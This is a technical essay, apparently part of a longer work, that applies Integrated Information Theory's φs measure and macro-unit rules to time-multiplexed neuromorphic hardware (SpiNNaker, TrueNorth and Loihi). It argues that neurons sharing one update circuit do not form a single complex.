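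Their simplest example has three XOR gates that receive one another's signals through copy gates, which act as a delay. The system has Φ = 0.25 when treated as nine separate elements and Φ = 1.875 when treated as three black boxes, each spanning two steps. These values come from an older measure and are not comparable with φs. The advantage depends on reliable parts. With copy gates that work only 60% of the time, the black boxes score 0.004 and the separate elements 0.010. *Intrinsic units* repeats the general result with the current measure. In its system of eight units, the best set at the fine grain has φs = 0.135, while two four-unit black boxes reach the 1.118 mentioned above.

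The theory therefore allows a neuron to have many parts or to take several steps to respond. The 2016 paper suggests that black boxes help most where the fine-grained system has causal bottlenecks, since a bottleneck inside a box no longer separates anything. A shared update circuit is a problem because it lies on the path between the two neurons and belongs to neither.

### The current rules for macro units

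*Intrinsic units* contains the most recent rules, under which a macro unit has exactly two states. If it had more, some mechanism inside it would have to distinguish them, and the coarse description would get credit for causal power that belongs to the fine one.

It must also be irreducible within, meaning that its parts, taken as a system of their own, must have a φs above zero and above that of any smaller system built from them. A larger or partly overlapping system may have a higher φs. Marshall and colleagues illustrate the condition with four noisy units in a square. Without vertical connections, each unit has φs = 0.024 by itself and each vertical pair has zero, so the pair is inadmissible. A very weak vertical connection raises the pair's φs to 0.005, which is still too low. The pair qualifies only when the connection is strong.

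This condition is stricter than the 2016 condition, which tested irreducibility by cutting between micro elements across the whole system. In the XOR example, the copy gates feed the XOR gate in their box and receive nothing back from it. The 2026 rule tests each box on its own, and such a box has φs = 0, so the boxes that illustrated black-boxing would apparently no longer qualify. The black boxes in the new paper do have weak internal feedback connections.

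Two further rules have the stated purpose of avoiding counting the same causal power twice. No micro unit may be part of two macro units in the same system. Outside units may carry signals during a macro step, but the analyst has to assign each of them to only one macro unit in a complex. Two separate complexes may still use the same background units.

To enforce this, the analyst replaces some signals with noise before computing the coarse transition table. An outside unit assigned to a macro unit keeps its inputs from that macro unit and from other outside units assigned to it, and its remaining inputs become noise. If an outside unit isn't assigned to any macro unit, all its inputs become noise. The analyst also prevents one macro unit from acting as a relay for another. When computing the next state of B, the analyst starts the parts of A at their true values, then replaces them with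 noise from the first hardware step onwards.

### Four places to put the circuit

The natural candidate at the scale of a tick is a system of two macro units, one for each neuron, each consisting of a register over four hardware steps. Each macro unit must have a positive φs of its own, but at the start of a tick its φs is zero because step 4 has just overwritten the register. An idle step at the end of the tick, in which the registers only keep their values, would fix this by raising each unit's φs to 1 ibit, and real cores often idle between ticks. The update circuit is a harder problem for this candidate.

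Suppose the analyst leaves the circuit outside both neurons. Under the 2016 rules, outside elements stay fixed for the whole macro step, so a sequencer fixed at step 1 never reaches step 2 and the tick never finishes. The 2026 rules are more realistic because they let the background keep running from its present state. But they replace the inputs of an unassigned unit with noise, so the circuit passes on no information about either register. In both cases A and B have no influence on each other, and φs is zero.

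One could instead assign the circuit, the buffers and the sequencer to one of the neurons. If they are assigned to B, the circuit can read B's register and deliver the result to A with the usual 90% reliability. It cannot read A's register, because an outside unit that serves B gets only noise from A. Influence therefore runs only from B to A, so a cut from A to B changes nothing and φs is again zero. Making the circuit part of B's macro unit, rather than background for it, fails even earlier, because a register and the circuit together have φs = 0 at the hardware step and so are not irreducible within.

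Assigning everything to A gives an even worse result. B's influence on A disappears, for the reason just given, and A's influence on B disappears because of the timing. The circuit reads A's register in step 2, and by then the rule against relays has turned that register's value into noise. The 2016 rules would also discount A's connection to B, because they count a black box's output only at one designated moment. Taken literally, this counts against taking turns, whichever neuron the circuit is assigned to, because a core that reads its neurons' outputs one after another reads nearly all of them after the first hardware step. It isn't clear that anyone intended this, since the published examples all involve units that send their signals at the same time.

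A third possibility is to make the circuit a macro unit of its own, so that the system consists of A, B and the circuit. Every influence of A on B then runs through a third unit and does not count under the rules. Nor can the circuit act as a hub connected to A and B in both directions over a tick, because step 1 overwrites its value from the end of the previous tick before any other unit has read it. As a macro unit at this time scale, the circuit therefore affects nothing, and any set that includes it has φs = 0.

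The remaining option is to merge all seven units into one core-sized macro unit, which avoids every question about sharing. With a free-running sequencer the merger is inadmissible, because the seven units have φs = 0 as a set, as do the five without the sequencer. With a sequencer that waits, φs might be positive, but it would also have to exceed the φs of every smaller system inside, including a single register that keeps its value. Even a successful merger would not recover the two neurons, because the registers have four joint states and a macro unit has two, so the description would lose some of what distinguishes the neurons. A single two-state unit can have a φs of at most 1 ibit, below the pair's 1.37. Such a unit would matter mainly as one member of a larger system that spans many cores.

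The rules thus reject all four treatments when the sequencer runs freely, and allow at most the merger when it waits. The shared version has the same transition table as the dedicated pair at the start of each tick, but none of these four treatments gives an admissible description in which that table belongs to two macro units.

### How firm the result is

When the sequencer runs freely, the zeros at the hardware step are certain, given the measure. They cover every set of two or more units except the sequencer's own pair of bits, and they need no search because the missing return connections are visible in the wiring. The result for the tick is less complete, because the treatments above are only the ones an engineer would think of. A single register over four steps allows 65,534 mappings from its history to a two-state macro unit, and two units over four steps allow about 10⁷⁷. The rules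 also permit mixing units with different time steps, though the ban on shared parts would count against many of the untested options. An exhaustive test of the groupings defined for the yeast model found that an average of 278 out of 124,176 had a positive value in a given state.

The comparison also slightly favours the dedicated pair because it treats A and B as micro units with no parts. A physical neuron circuit has many parts, and under the 2026 rules they would have to influence one another in a loop before they could be treated as a unit. An integrate-and-fire neuron with its own circuit could meet this requirement, since the circuit reads the membrane potential and writes it back, but a neuron that merely copies its input has no such loop. On a shared core, every neuron has the same kind of loop, but all the loops go through the same circuit.

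*Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) revises the measure and finds that macro units can still score higher than their parts, but whether they do depends on how deterministic the system is. The rules about shared parts do not depend on the measure, so the revision offers no way to divide the circuit between two neurons.

The ban on sharing itself seems most open to argument. It is meant to prevent double counting, and a defender of the shared core could reply that nothing is counted twice here. The circuit works for A in step 1 and for B in step 2, so each neuron could be credited with the circuit during its own turn. The 2026 framework comes close to allowing this, because it lets different micro units determine a macro unit's state at different moments. But the list of parts and the assignment of the background stay the same throughout the macro step, so a circuit cannot be transferred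 from one neuron to the next halfway through a tick. *Intrinsic units* gives a reason for not counting a part twice at once, but none of its examples involves a part that passes from one unit to another.

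## SpiNNaker: neurons simulated by software on ARM processors

Each SpiNNaker neuron core is a small general-purpose processor, and its neurons are numbers that a program updates. No circuit on the chip is designed to be a neuron. Of the three chips, SpiNNaker is the closest to the 117-unit computer, so the published analysis of that computer applies to it most directly.

### A million small processors

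*sPyNNaker* (Rhodes, Bogdan and colleagues, 2018) describes the SpiNNaker hardware and the software that the Manchester group uses to simulate neurons on it. Each chip has 18 cores, each built around an ARM968, a low-power processor running at 200 MHz. Each core has 32 kB of local memory for its program and 64 kB for its data. The cores share 128 MB of slower memory, which they reach through direct memory access (DMA) controllers, circuits that copy blocks of data without occupying the processor.

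The designers sized the machine by its synapses, because handling spikes takes most of the computing time. They aimed for a billion neurons with a thousand connections each, firing ten times a second on average, so the machine must deliver 10¹³ spikes to target neurons every second. At 20 instructions per delivery, this requires about a million cores, or one for every thousand neurons. The full machine has 1,036,800 cores on about 57,600 chips, according to *Neuromorphic Processing and Sensing* (2020). Typically 16 cores on each chip do the processing, one monitors the chip and one is a spare.

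Chips share no memory with one another and communicate by sending packets, as *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) explains. Each chip has a router with links to six neighbouring chips. The router looks up the sending neuron's 32-bit key in a table and copies the packet to every core and link listed for that key, so one packet can reach many targets, like a spike travelling down a branching axon.

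### One millisecond on one core

A timer interrupts the processor at the start of every tick, usually once per millisecond, or every 200,000 clock cycles. The program first updates the input currents of all the neurons on the core and then goes through the neurons one at a time. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, it computes

V(t + Δt) = E + R·I − e^(−Δt/τ) · (E + R·I − V(t))

where V is the membrane potential, E the resting potential, I the input current, R the membrane resistance and τ the time constant of the leak. Suppose that neuron 12 is at its resting potential of −65 mV, that R·I is 20 mV and that τ is 20 ms. One tick then raises its potential to about −64 mV. If the new value is above the threshold, the program resets it and sends a packet with the neuron's key. After a spike, the neuron ignores its input for a set period, and the program skips this calculation until the period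 ends. When the program has dealt with all its neurons and any waiting spikes, the processor sleeps until the next tick.

A core with 1,000 neurons has only 200 cycles per tick for each neuron, including the time it spends on incoming spikes. Computing an exponential would take about 100 cycles, so the software calculates the factor e^(−Δt/τ) before the simulation starts. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* gives 1,000 neurons per core as the maximum for this simple type of neuron. The usual synapse format in the 2018 software identifies the target neuron with 8 bits, which limits a core to 256 neurons. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* uses a shorter tick of 0.1 ms, which leaves the core 20,000 cycles per tick.

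When a spike packet reaches the core, the processor interrupts this loop just long enough to queue the sender's identity. The program then looks up the address of the sender's connections in the chip's shared memory, and the DMA controller copies them into local memory. Each connection is one 32-bit word. In an example from Rhodes and colleagues, the word contains a weight of 589 (the integer code for 1.15 nanoamperes), a delay of ten ticks, a flag for inhibition and the target neuron's number, 12. The program adds 589 to the inhibitory input that neuron 12 will receive after that delay.

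Two neurons on the same core communicate in the same way. The spike leaves the core as a packet, passes through the router and comes back, and the program then fetches the connection from the shared memory.

### Memory that nothing is reading

*Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) describes SpiNNaker's cores as standard von Neumann computing blocks. The processor is the shared update circuit. The sequencer consists of the program counter, a register that holds the address of the next instruction, and the loop variable that records which neuron is next.

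The neurons influence this sequencer, because a neuron that fires makes the program take a different branch and an arriving packet delays the loop. One therefore cannot obtain φs = 0 from a missing return path, as one could in the two-neuron circuit. The core still has no effect on the clock, but an analyst can leave the clock in the background and look for a complex among the other parts.

A different cut gives zero for almost all of these other parts. Local data memory delivers a word in about 5 nanoseconds, or one clock cycle, and each word holds one membrane potential. While the processor reads neuron 12's potential, neuron 13's potential stays in its memory cells and affects nothing else. Replacing the signals leaving those cells with noise would change nothing, because the address currently selects another word. Any set that contains one of those unread bits and at least one other unit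 therefore has φs = 0 at that cycle. The core has 24,576 words of local memory and reads at most a few of them at once.

(This cut also narrows the question that remained open for the two-neuron circuit with a waiting sequencer. At every hardware step at least one of its registers is unread, so its eight units together have φs = 0, and only smaller sets still need checking.)

At the scale of a clock cycle, then, no complex includes the stored potentials of two neurons. If the theory admits single units, each bit in memory that keeps its value can be a complex on its own, like the idle registers in the worked example, and the data memory of one core could contain as many as 524,288 of them. The processor may contain somewhat larger complexes, because its program counter selects the next instruction and an instruction can change the program counter, forming a loop. Calculating φs for that loop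 would require the processor's gate-level circuit diagram, but no value of φs would make the unread neurons part of the complex.

The result for the stored neurons depends only on the measure and on how addressed memory works. It is about as secure as such a result can be, although stray electrical coupling between real memory cells might make the value very slightly positive instead of exactly zero.

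Over a whole tick, the neurons on a core influence one another, but the connections between them run outside the core, through the router and the shared memory. A candidate set limited to the core leaves the router and memory in the background. Adding them to the set restores the path, but every route between neurons on the core still passes through the processor that updates them. Under the rules for macro units, two neurons cannot share that processor, just as they cannot share the circuit in the worked example. The neurons on a SpiNNaker core therefore probably do not form a complex at this scale either, though this part of the verdict is less certain, for the same reasons as in that example.

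### Replacing the neuron model

The neuron in this software is a set of interchangeable pieces of C code. One piece governs how synaptic input decays, another how the potential changes, another when the neuron fires. A user who wants more lifelike behaviour can replace the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the Izhikevich model, which has a second variable, u, for recovery after a spike:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

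With suitable parameters, this neuron fires in bursts, which the simpler one does not. Replacing the simpler neuron with this one changes the contents of the instruction memory but not the wiring. Other cores in the same simulation run programs with no neuron model, for example to generate random input spikes or to delay spikes.

Loading a program moves the core to a different row of its transition matrix, as it does in the 117-unit computer. Since φs depends on the present state, the new row could matter, and a different program may well change which small sets inside the processor count as complexes. But the cut at an unread memory word works under either program, because both use the same memory and read it one word at a time. Researchers routinely replace the programs on a SpiNNaker core, so it is a practical case of the independence from software that Findlay and colleagues claim for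 their computer.

### How a core differs from a desktop machine

The most obvious difference between SpiNNaker and a desktop computer is that SpiNNaker has many more processors. This changes nothing inside a core, where a thousand neurons still depend on one processor. It does add many paths between cores, and whether whole cores could form a larger system is a separate question.

The machine also has no global clock. One clock signal drives everything within a core, but each core responds to its own timer. Timers on the same board share a crystal and stay aligned, while timers on different boards can drift slightly apart. Rhodes and colleagues report no mechanism that synchronises the cores once they are running. A core that receives too many spikes may also finish its loop late and catch up during a quieter period. These effects make the arrival times of packets at other cores a little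 less predictable.

Local memory changes the inside of a core by putting the neurons' states next to the processor, much as caches in desktop processors keep copies of recently used data close by. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems*, SpiNNaker does not solve the von Neumann bottleneck, the limited traffic between processor and memory. Engineers care about this bottleneck because it affects speed and energy use, but it also concerns the same narrow path that matters to IIT. Moving the memory closer makes the path shorter and faster, but the processor still uses it one word at a time.

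Finally, the router can drop a packet that traffic has blocked for too long and raise an interrupt so that software can respond, as *SpiNNTools* (2018) explains. Even neurons on the same core communicate through the router, so a dropped packet can mean that a spike between them is lost. This removes an influence that one neuron would otherwise have had on the other and adds no new connection between them.

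### SpiNNaker2

*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, which the Technical University of Dresden developed with Manchester. Each chip has 152 processing elements, each with a newer ARM processor, 128 kB of memory and several accelerators. As in the first generation, a timer wakes the processors at each tick, and each one processes the spikes from the previous tick and then updates its neurons in software. In one test, a single element handled 1,024 neurons and 12 million synaptic events per second.

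Incoming spikes no longer interrupt the processor. A separate circuit puts them in a queue in memory, and the program reads the queue at the next tick. This removes one way that neurons influenced the sequencer, although a long queue still delays the loop.

The activity of the simulated neurons can, however, feed back to the clock and change its frequency, which never happens in the 117-unit computer. Scholze and colleagues ran a network of 7,859 neurons that recognises hand gestures on 57 processing elements. Each element switched from 150 to 300 MHz whenever the number of spikes it had received passed a threshold, which used 28% less energy than running at the higher speed throughout. This influence is very narrow, since it only selects between two speeds once per tick, and it does not affect the memory words that the processor is not reading.

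Neither generation of SpiNNaker gives a neuron its own circuit. The second generation has accelerators that compute exponentials and logarithms, generate random numbers, round results and multiply matrices. *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) presents them as additions to the flexible processor kept from the first generation. The matrix unit comes closest to giving a neuron its own circuit. It has 64 cells that multiply and add in parallel, and each cell accumulates one output value during an operation. If the outputs stood for neurons, 64 neurons would each have an adder until the next operation assigned the cells to other neurons. In the spiking experiments of Scholze and colleagues, however, the ARM processor updated the neurons.

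Larger installations do not change this. The Dresden machine has reached 5 million cores on about 35,000 chips, and the software for running it at full scale is still in development. In November 2025, SpiNNcloud (2025), which sells SpiNNaker2 systems, announced one for the University of Texas at San Antonio with capacity for over 393 million neurons. In October 2026, the company, now named Sparxity (2026), announced another system, JUBIS, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. The company describes JUBIS by its expected speed and energy savings, which do not show how its circuits would handle a neuron.

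The neuron counts for such machines already assume time-multiplexing. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States received a SpiNNaker2 system called Braunfels in early 2025, with 24 boards of 48 chips each. Sandia's *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* gives its capacity as 175 million neurons, which is almost exactly 1,000 for each of its 175,104 processing elements. The first joint projects on Braunfels have run numerical simulations, including random walks that calculate how heat flows through a design.

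## TrueNorth: 256 neurons on one fixed-function circuit

Each TrueNorth core contains one small circuit that can only update integrate-and-fire neurons, and the core's 256 neurons take turns on it. The chip has no processors that run programs, so it lacks some of the features that broke up the 117-unit computer, but the neurons in each core still share a circuit.

### 4,096 identical cores

IBM developed TrueNorth for SyNAPSE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and presented it in 2014 in *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface*. The chip has 5.4 billion transistors, 4,096 cores, a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Modha (2014), who led the project, reports in *Breaking News* that it consumes 70 milliwatts. IBM later built NorthPole, the last stage in the history Modha (2025) outlines in *EE Times Interview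 by Sunny Bains*. There seems to be no recent public report of anyone still using TrueNorth.

A core receives spikes on 256 input lines, which IBM calls axons. For every pair of an axon and a neuron, one bit records whether a synapse connects them, which makes 65,536 bits per core. The strength of the synapse depends on two other settings. Each axon belongs to one of four types, and each neuron has one weight for each type. *Spiking Linear Dynamical Systems on Neuromorphic Hardware for Low-Power Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2018) gives the weight between axon i and neuron j as

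w_ij = b_ij · s_j^(G_i)

where b_ij is the synapse bit, G_i is the type of axon i, and s_j^(G_i) is neuron j's weight for that type. Two axons of the same type therefore affect a neuron equally strongly, if they affect it at all.

A neuron that fires sends its spike to exactly one axon, on its own core or another. Through that axon it can reach up to 256 neurons, all on the axon's core. *A Digital Neuromorphic Architecture Efficiently Facilitating Complex Synaptic Response Functions* (2017) explains that if a neuron has to reach two cores, the network needs two copies of it. Two neurons on the same core can influence each other only if their spikes go back to that core's axons.

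### One tick of a core

*Compass* (Preissl, Wong et al., 2012) reports that a signal reaches every core 1,000 times a second and starts a new tick. *Multiplexing physical neurons to optimize power and area* (Alcarez-Icaza Rivera, Arthur et al., 2015), a patent that IBM filed two years before it presented the chip, lists the steps that follow. A patent covers possible designs rather than one product, but two later accounts of TrueNorth agree with this one. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (Rajendran, Sebastian et al., 2019) describes one digital neuron circuit per core that up to 256 neurons share. *FPGA Based Emulation Environment for Neuromorphic Architectures* (Valancius, Richter et al., 2020) describes a version of the core, rebuilt on a reprogrammable chip, that also evaluates the neurons in sequence.

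The core first reads its scheduler, a small memory with a row for each axon and a column for each of 16 successive ticks. The column for the current tick shows which axons have a spike. The core then reads neuron 0's row from its main memory. In the version that Valancius and colleagues built, a row has 386 bits: 256 synapse bits, 100 bits for the neuron's potential and settings, and 30 bits that specify where and when to deliver its spikes.

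Suppose axons 3, 90 and 200 have spikes, and the core has reached neuron 7, whose potential is 40 and whose threshold is 50. The row for neuron 7 contains a 1 for axons 3 and 200 and a 0 for axon 90. The circuit adds neuron 7's weight for the type of axon 3, which is 12, ignores axon 90, and adds the weight for the type of axon 200, which is −5. It then applies a leak of −1, which leaves 46. The running total briefly reached 52, but the neuron does not fire because the circuit checks the threshold only after adding all the inputs and the leak. It writes 46 back to row 7, and the same adder starts on neuron 8.

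If a neuron's potential passes the threshold, the circuit resets it and sends a spike packet. The packet contains the horizontal and vertical distance to the destination core, the number of the target axon, and a four-bit delivery tick. The scheduler at the destination then writes a 1 in the matching row and column. Four bits can select any of the 16 columns, but one belongs to the tick in progress, so delays run from 1 to 15 ticks. If a packet arrives too late for its column, the core drops it and raises an error flag.

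### A crossbar made of memory

Diagrams of TrueNorth usually show a core as a crossbar, a grid with horizontal lines for axons, vertical lines that feed the neurons, and a synapse at each crossing. Both *Spiking Optical Flow for Event-based Sensors Using IBM's TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System* (2017) and IEEE Circuits and Systems Magazine (2022) describe each axon as fanning out to all the neurons in parallel. That is a fair description of a whole tick, and the crossbar saves traffic because one packet can deliver a spike to all 256 neurons.

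Physically, though, the grid is a block of static memory. *Building block of a programmable neuromorphic substrate* (Arthur, Ben Dayan Rubin and Imam, 2012) already uses the term "SRAM crossbar memory" for the grid in IBM's previous core. A TrueNorth core reads each row once per tick, and a synapse bit affects nothing until the core reads its row, so the 65,536 synapses are not wires that all carry signals at once.

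Preissl and colleagues describe the tick in a different order, in which the core goes through its axons and delivers each spike to all the neurons connected to that axon. The patent also describes this order, for a core without a shared circuit. Reading one axon yields 256 synapse bits, one for each neuron, which is convenient if every neuron has its own adder. With a single adder, it is simpler to process one neuron at a time and go through its axons. Both orders produce the same spikes, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms and the threshold check comes last.

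The patent also describes a core with several circuits, each serving some of the neurons, and a "tall" design in which neurons from different cores share one circuit. Designers can therefore choose the number of circuits based on power and area without changing the simulated network, but under IIT the resulting designs must count as different systems.

### Matching a simulator spike for spike

IBM wanted the chip to produce exactly the same spikes as Compass, a program that simulates TrueNorth cores on an ordinary supercomputer. Preissl and colleagues call this match "one-to-one equivalence" and describe Compass as the contract between the chip's designers and application developers.

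To make the match possible, IBM avoided analog neurons, which are harder to reproduce exactly in software. The weights, leak and threshold can include some noise, but this comes from pseudo-random number generators with configurable seeds, so the same seed gives the same noise every time. *Cognitive computing building block*, which presents IBM's neuron model, lists reproducible randomness among its features and puts the size of the neuron circuit at only 1,272 logic gates. (Repeatable noise of this kind is still deterministic, which matters for the revised version of IIT's measure.)

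The match let IBM's engineers develop applications before any chips existed. They could also check the chip's logic against Compass, including with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change. Before production, Modha offered a $1,000 bottle of champagne to anyone who found a bug, but nobody found one. A year later, the finished chip passed its unit, regression, functional and multi-chip communication tests.

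The equivalence applies only to the spikes, not to the physical steps that produce them. Compass divides the simulated cores among parallel threads, which deliver spikes to the neurons, update the neurons and then exchange messages. Its largest reported run simulated 256 million cores on 262,144 processors, 388 times slower than real time. Valancius and colleagues added a third implementation, which replaces the chip's 269-state asynchronous controller with an eight-state clocked one. They checked it against Compass on matrix multiplication and against published TrueNorth results on handwritten digits. A TrueNorth network can therefore run on three machines with very different wiring.

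### Which bottlenecks remain

Preissl and colleagues claim that TrueNorth breaks the von Neumann bottleneck because each core keeps its memory next to its computing circuit and only spikes enter or leave. This is reasonable as an engineering claim. A core has no program counter and fetches no instructions, and its circuit receives a row of hundreds of bits at a time, whereas SpiNNaker's processor reads 32-bit words. The hardware fixes the order of operations. Users can choose among several kinds of leak, threshold and reset, but they cannot program a different neuron model.

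The core's settings still serve partly as a program. While running a network, the core reads the synapse bits, weights, thresholds and destinations, but in the patent's pseudo-code it writes back only the potential. The patent also covers synapses that learn, but Modha mentions learning only as a future addition to TrueNorth. The potential takes up 9 bits of the 386-bit row, and the other 377 influence the update circuit but receive no input from it, like the stored table in the 117-unit computer. Any set that contains one of those 377 bits and at least one other unit therefore has φs = 0.

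These settings, which include all of the core's synapses, make up about 98% of its main memory. As background conditions, they still determine how the other units respond. But as long as the network does not rewrite them, none of the chip's 256 million synapses can be part of a complex of two or more units.

The remaining bottleneck is the shared update circuit, which corresponds to the multiplexer in the 117-unit computer. The rebuilt core has about 1,970 look-up tables, the basic logic elements of a reprogrammable chip. All 256 neurons depend on the update circuit, which uses 39 of these tables, or about 2%.

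### A controller that responds to the data

The simplest proof that φs = 0 for the two-neuron circuit relied on a freely running sequencer, but TrueNorth's sequencer, which IBM calls the token controller, does not run freely. The 1,000 Hz signal starts each tick, and within a tick the controller moves to the next step when the current one is complete. Given that signal, Modha must mean that the chip has no fast clock timing every operation when he writes that it "has no clock".

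Valancius and colleagues describe the original controller as having 269 states, 256 of which correspond to the axons. In each of these 256 states, the controller checks whether the axon has a spike and whether a synapse connects it to the current neuron. If both are true, the controller sends the details to the neuron circuit through a network of request and acknowledgement signals. Otherwise it goes straight to the next axon. Later, it sends a packet only if the neuron has reached its threshold.

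The spikes, synapses and potential therefore all influence the controller, so the proof from one-way influence now works only for the source of the 1,000 Hz signal. The data can change how long a step takes and whether a packet goes out, but not the order in which the controller processes axons and neurons.

The proof from unread memory, which applied to SpiNNaker, still works for TrueNorth. While the core is updating neuron 7, nothing reads the potentials in the other 255 rows, so none of their bits can form a complex with any other unit. A busy neuron delays the core's next read, but the core still never reads two rows together. TrueNorth's event-driven control therefore means the simplest proof can't be used, but it doesn't make the stored neurons part of one system. If a core had four circuits, as the patent would allow, 252 rows would still be unread at any moment, and the four neurons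 being updated would not affect one another before the next tick.

A complex could still exist among the controller, the neuron circuit and the potential of the neuron being updated. While the circuit adds a weight, carries pass only from lower bits to higher ones. The highest bit of the total therefore has no influence on the bits below it, so the bits of the total by themselves have φs = 0. The threshold check does create a return path, because it depends on the high bits and can reset every bit. Calculating the φs of whatever complex exists at that moment would require the gate-level design, but the complex could contain the potential of only one neuron.

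### Steps of a tick or longer

An engineer would describe a TrueNorth core tick by tick, as 256 neurons that change together. Two stored potentials cannot affect each other within one tick, because when neuron 7 fires, its packet sets a bit in a scheduler, and the core uses that bit in the next tick at the earliest. For neurons 7 and 8 to influence each other's potentials, a time step has to cover at least two ticks, in which the shared circuit performs 512 neuron updates.

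The analyst could avoid this by treating "has just fired", instead of the potential, as the neuron's state. A step of one tick would then be enough. But between ticks, this state is a bit in the scheduler, in a column that changes with every tick. In the original design, 16 control blocks pass a token among themselves to mark the present column. All the neurons that send spikes to that core depend on the same token, so the analyst would have replaced one shared part with another.

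The rules for macro units cause the same problem here as in the two-neuron circuit. Each neuron's state in that circuit was a single bit, which could count as a unit by itself if the tick ended with an idle step. A nine-bit potential cannot count as a unit by itself, because its bits affect one another only through the adder and are not irreducible within if the adder is left out. No part may belong to two macro units, so at most one of the 256 neurons could include the adder, and the other 255 would be inadmissible.

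The published rules therefore give no complex containing two neurons from the same TrueNorth core, either at the hardware step or under the obvious groupings over longer steps. As with SpiNNaker, the result is firmer for the hardware step.

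## Loihi and Loihi 2: asynchronous cores that wait for one another

Intel's Loihi has no global clock, so neighbouring circuits control one another's timing, and its cores can rewrite their own synaptic weights while they run. Both features add return connections, whose absence gave several of the simpler circuits φs = 0, but neither feature gives a neuron its own circuit.

### A tick inside the core

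Intel introduced the Loihi chip in *Loihi* (2018) as a research processor with programmable learning rules. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) gives its capacity as 131,072 neurons on 128 cores, or 1,024 per core. Each core has 128 kB of memory for synapses and 20 kB for routing tables. Three small x86 processors at the edge of the chip convert data and handle management tasks.

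Each Loihi core implements its neurons "in a time multiplexed manner", according to the abstract of an Intel talk at ISQED, a chip-design conference. *Mapping Spiking Neural Networks onto a Manycore Neuromorphic Architecture* (2018), a paper on Loihi's compiler, calls neurons "independent computing units", but it is describing the spiking network, not its implementation on a core. Davies (2019), in *Loihi Architecture overview*, draws a core's neurons side by side and notes that the diagram unrolls the time-multiplexing in space.

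The core has four main blocks, each with its own memories. Suppose a spike packet arrives with the number of an input axon. The synapse block looks up that axon's list of connections, which includes one to neuron 7 with a weight of 12 and a delay of two ticks. The dendrite block keeps a running total of each neuron's input for each coming tick, and the core adds 12 to neuron 7's total for two ticks ahead. The core can process up to four such additions in parallel.

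When that tick comes, the neuron circuit reads neuron 7's total and updates two stored numbers, an input current u and a membrane potential v:

u(t) = (1 − d_u) · u(t − 1) + input

v(t) = (1 − d_v) · v(t − 1) + u(t)

d_u and d_v set how fast u and v decay. If u was 20 and d_u is 0.1, the new current is 18 + 12 = 30. If v was 60 and d_v is 0.05, the new potential is 57 + 30 = 87. With a threshold of 100, the neuron does not fire, and the circuit moves on to neuron 8. If neuron 7 had fired, the axon block would have looked up its destinations and sent a packet to each core with target neurons. The learning block, which can change the weights, runs at longer intervals.

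One neuron update takes 9.6 nanoseconds, according to Davies (2022), in *INRC Spring 2022 Workshop*. At that rate, a full core needs about 10 microseconds to update its 1,024 neurons, plus the time spikes take. Users often set the tick to one millisecond, which leaves the core idle for most of each tick.

### How all the cores reach the next tick

SpiNNaker's cores rely on timers, and TrueNorth's on a shared signal sent 1,000 times a second. Loihi's cores instead exchange messages when they have finished, a method called barrier synchronisation. *Neuromorphic Core And Chip Traffic Control*, an Intel patent application (Davies, Lines and Tse, 2018), explains that a fixed waiting period would have to be long enough for the worst congestion, so most of it would usually be wasted.

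The application covers several variants, and the main one is easiest to follow on an imaginary chip with four cores in a square:

1. The southeast core updates its neurons, sends its spikes and then sends two barrier messages, one north and one west.
2. The northeast and southwest cores each wait for one barrier message. When they have also finished their own work, they send barrier messages on to the northwest core.
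3. The northwest core waits for both. Barrier messages use the same channels as spike packets and push earlier packets ahead of them, so by now every spike travelling north or west has arrived.
4. The northwest core sends a second wave of barrier messages south and east, which clears the spikes travelling in those directions.
5. Each core starts the next tick as soon as the second wave has passed it.

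The northwest core therefore starts slightly before the southeast one. Spikes it sends in the new tick can overtake the barrier messages, because those messages stop at every core on the way while spikes travel straight through the routers. So each spike packet includes the last one or two bits of the tick number, and a core that receives a packet too early stores it for later. Davies and colleagues say the barriers keep the chip's operation deterministic, even though ticks may take different amounts of real time.

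Under IIT, this removes one source of zeros, the one-way influence of a signal like TrueNorth's. On a Loihi chip running at full speed, the activity of a core's neurons helps determine when that core's next tick begins. But the return path runs through the other cores, so it is background in any analysis of a single core. Whether it could help join whole cores into one system is a separate question. The path also operates only once per tick and carries no information about which neurons fired.

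### Requests and acknowledgements

Inside a core, the same kind of waiting happens on a much smaller scale. Davies's 2018 slides show the core's logic divided into many small blocks, each with its own asynchronous controller. In the usual form of this design, stages pass results to one another through a handshake. A stage that has finished puts its result on a set of wires and raises a request signal. It then holds the result steady until the next stage has room to copy it and returns an acknowledgement.

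This influence runs both ways, unlike that of a free-running clock. The earlier stage affects when the later one acts, and the later stage can delay the earlier one. For example, if the axon block is busy sending packets for neuron 6, neuron 7 may have to wait in the preceding stage.

A textbook controller shows how much integration this could add, though Loihi's own controllers may be more elaborate. Its single output wire serves as both the request to the next stage and the acknowledgement to the previous one. The output turns on when the previous stage is on and the next is off, turns off when the previous stage is off and the next is on, and otherwise keeps its value. The table shows two neighbouring controllers, X and Y, while the stage before X is on and the stage after Y is off. The last two columns give the loss on the effect side, in ibits, from cutting each connection.

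| Present state (X Y) | Next state | Cut from Y to X | Cut from X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

In state 01, X is waiting for Y to clear. Y affects X, because X would have switched on if Y had been off. But Y will stay on whatever X does, so cutting the connection from X to Y removes nothing and φs is zero. State 10 is the same with X and Y swapped, and in state 11 neither controller makes any difference to the other. All the cuts cause a loss only in state 00. The pair's φs then depends on the cause side, and therefore on what the neighbouring stages were doing a moment earlier.

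Handshakes therefore give a circuit diagram arrows in both directions, which IIT requires, but most of the time some of those arrows have no effect. Handshakes also mainly control when data moves. The data still passes forward from stage to stage, and a value in a later stage can affect an earlier stage only by changing how long the later stage takes.

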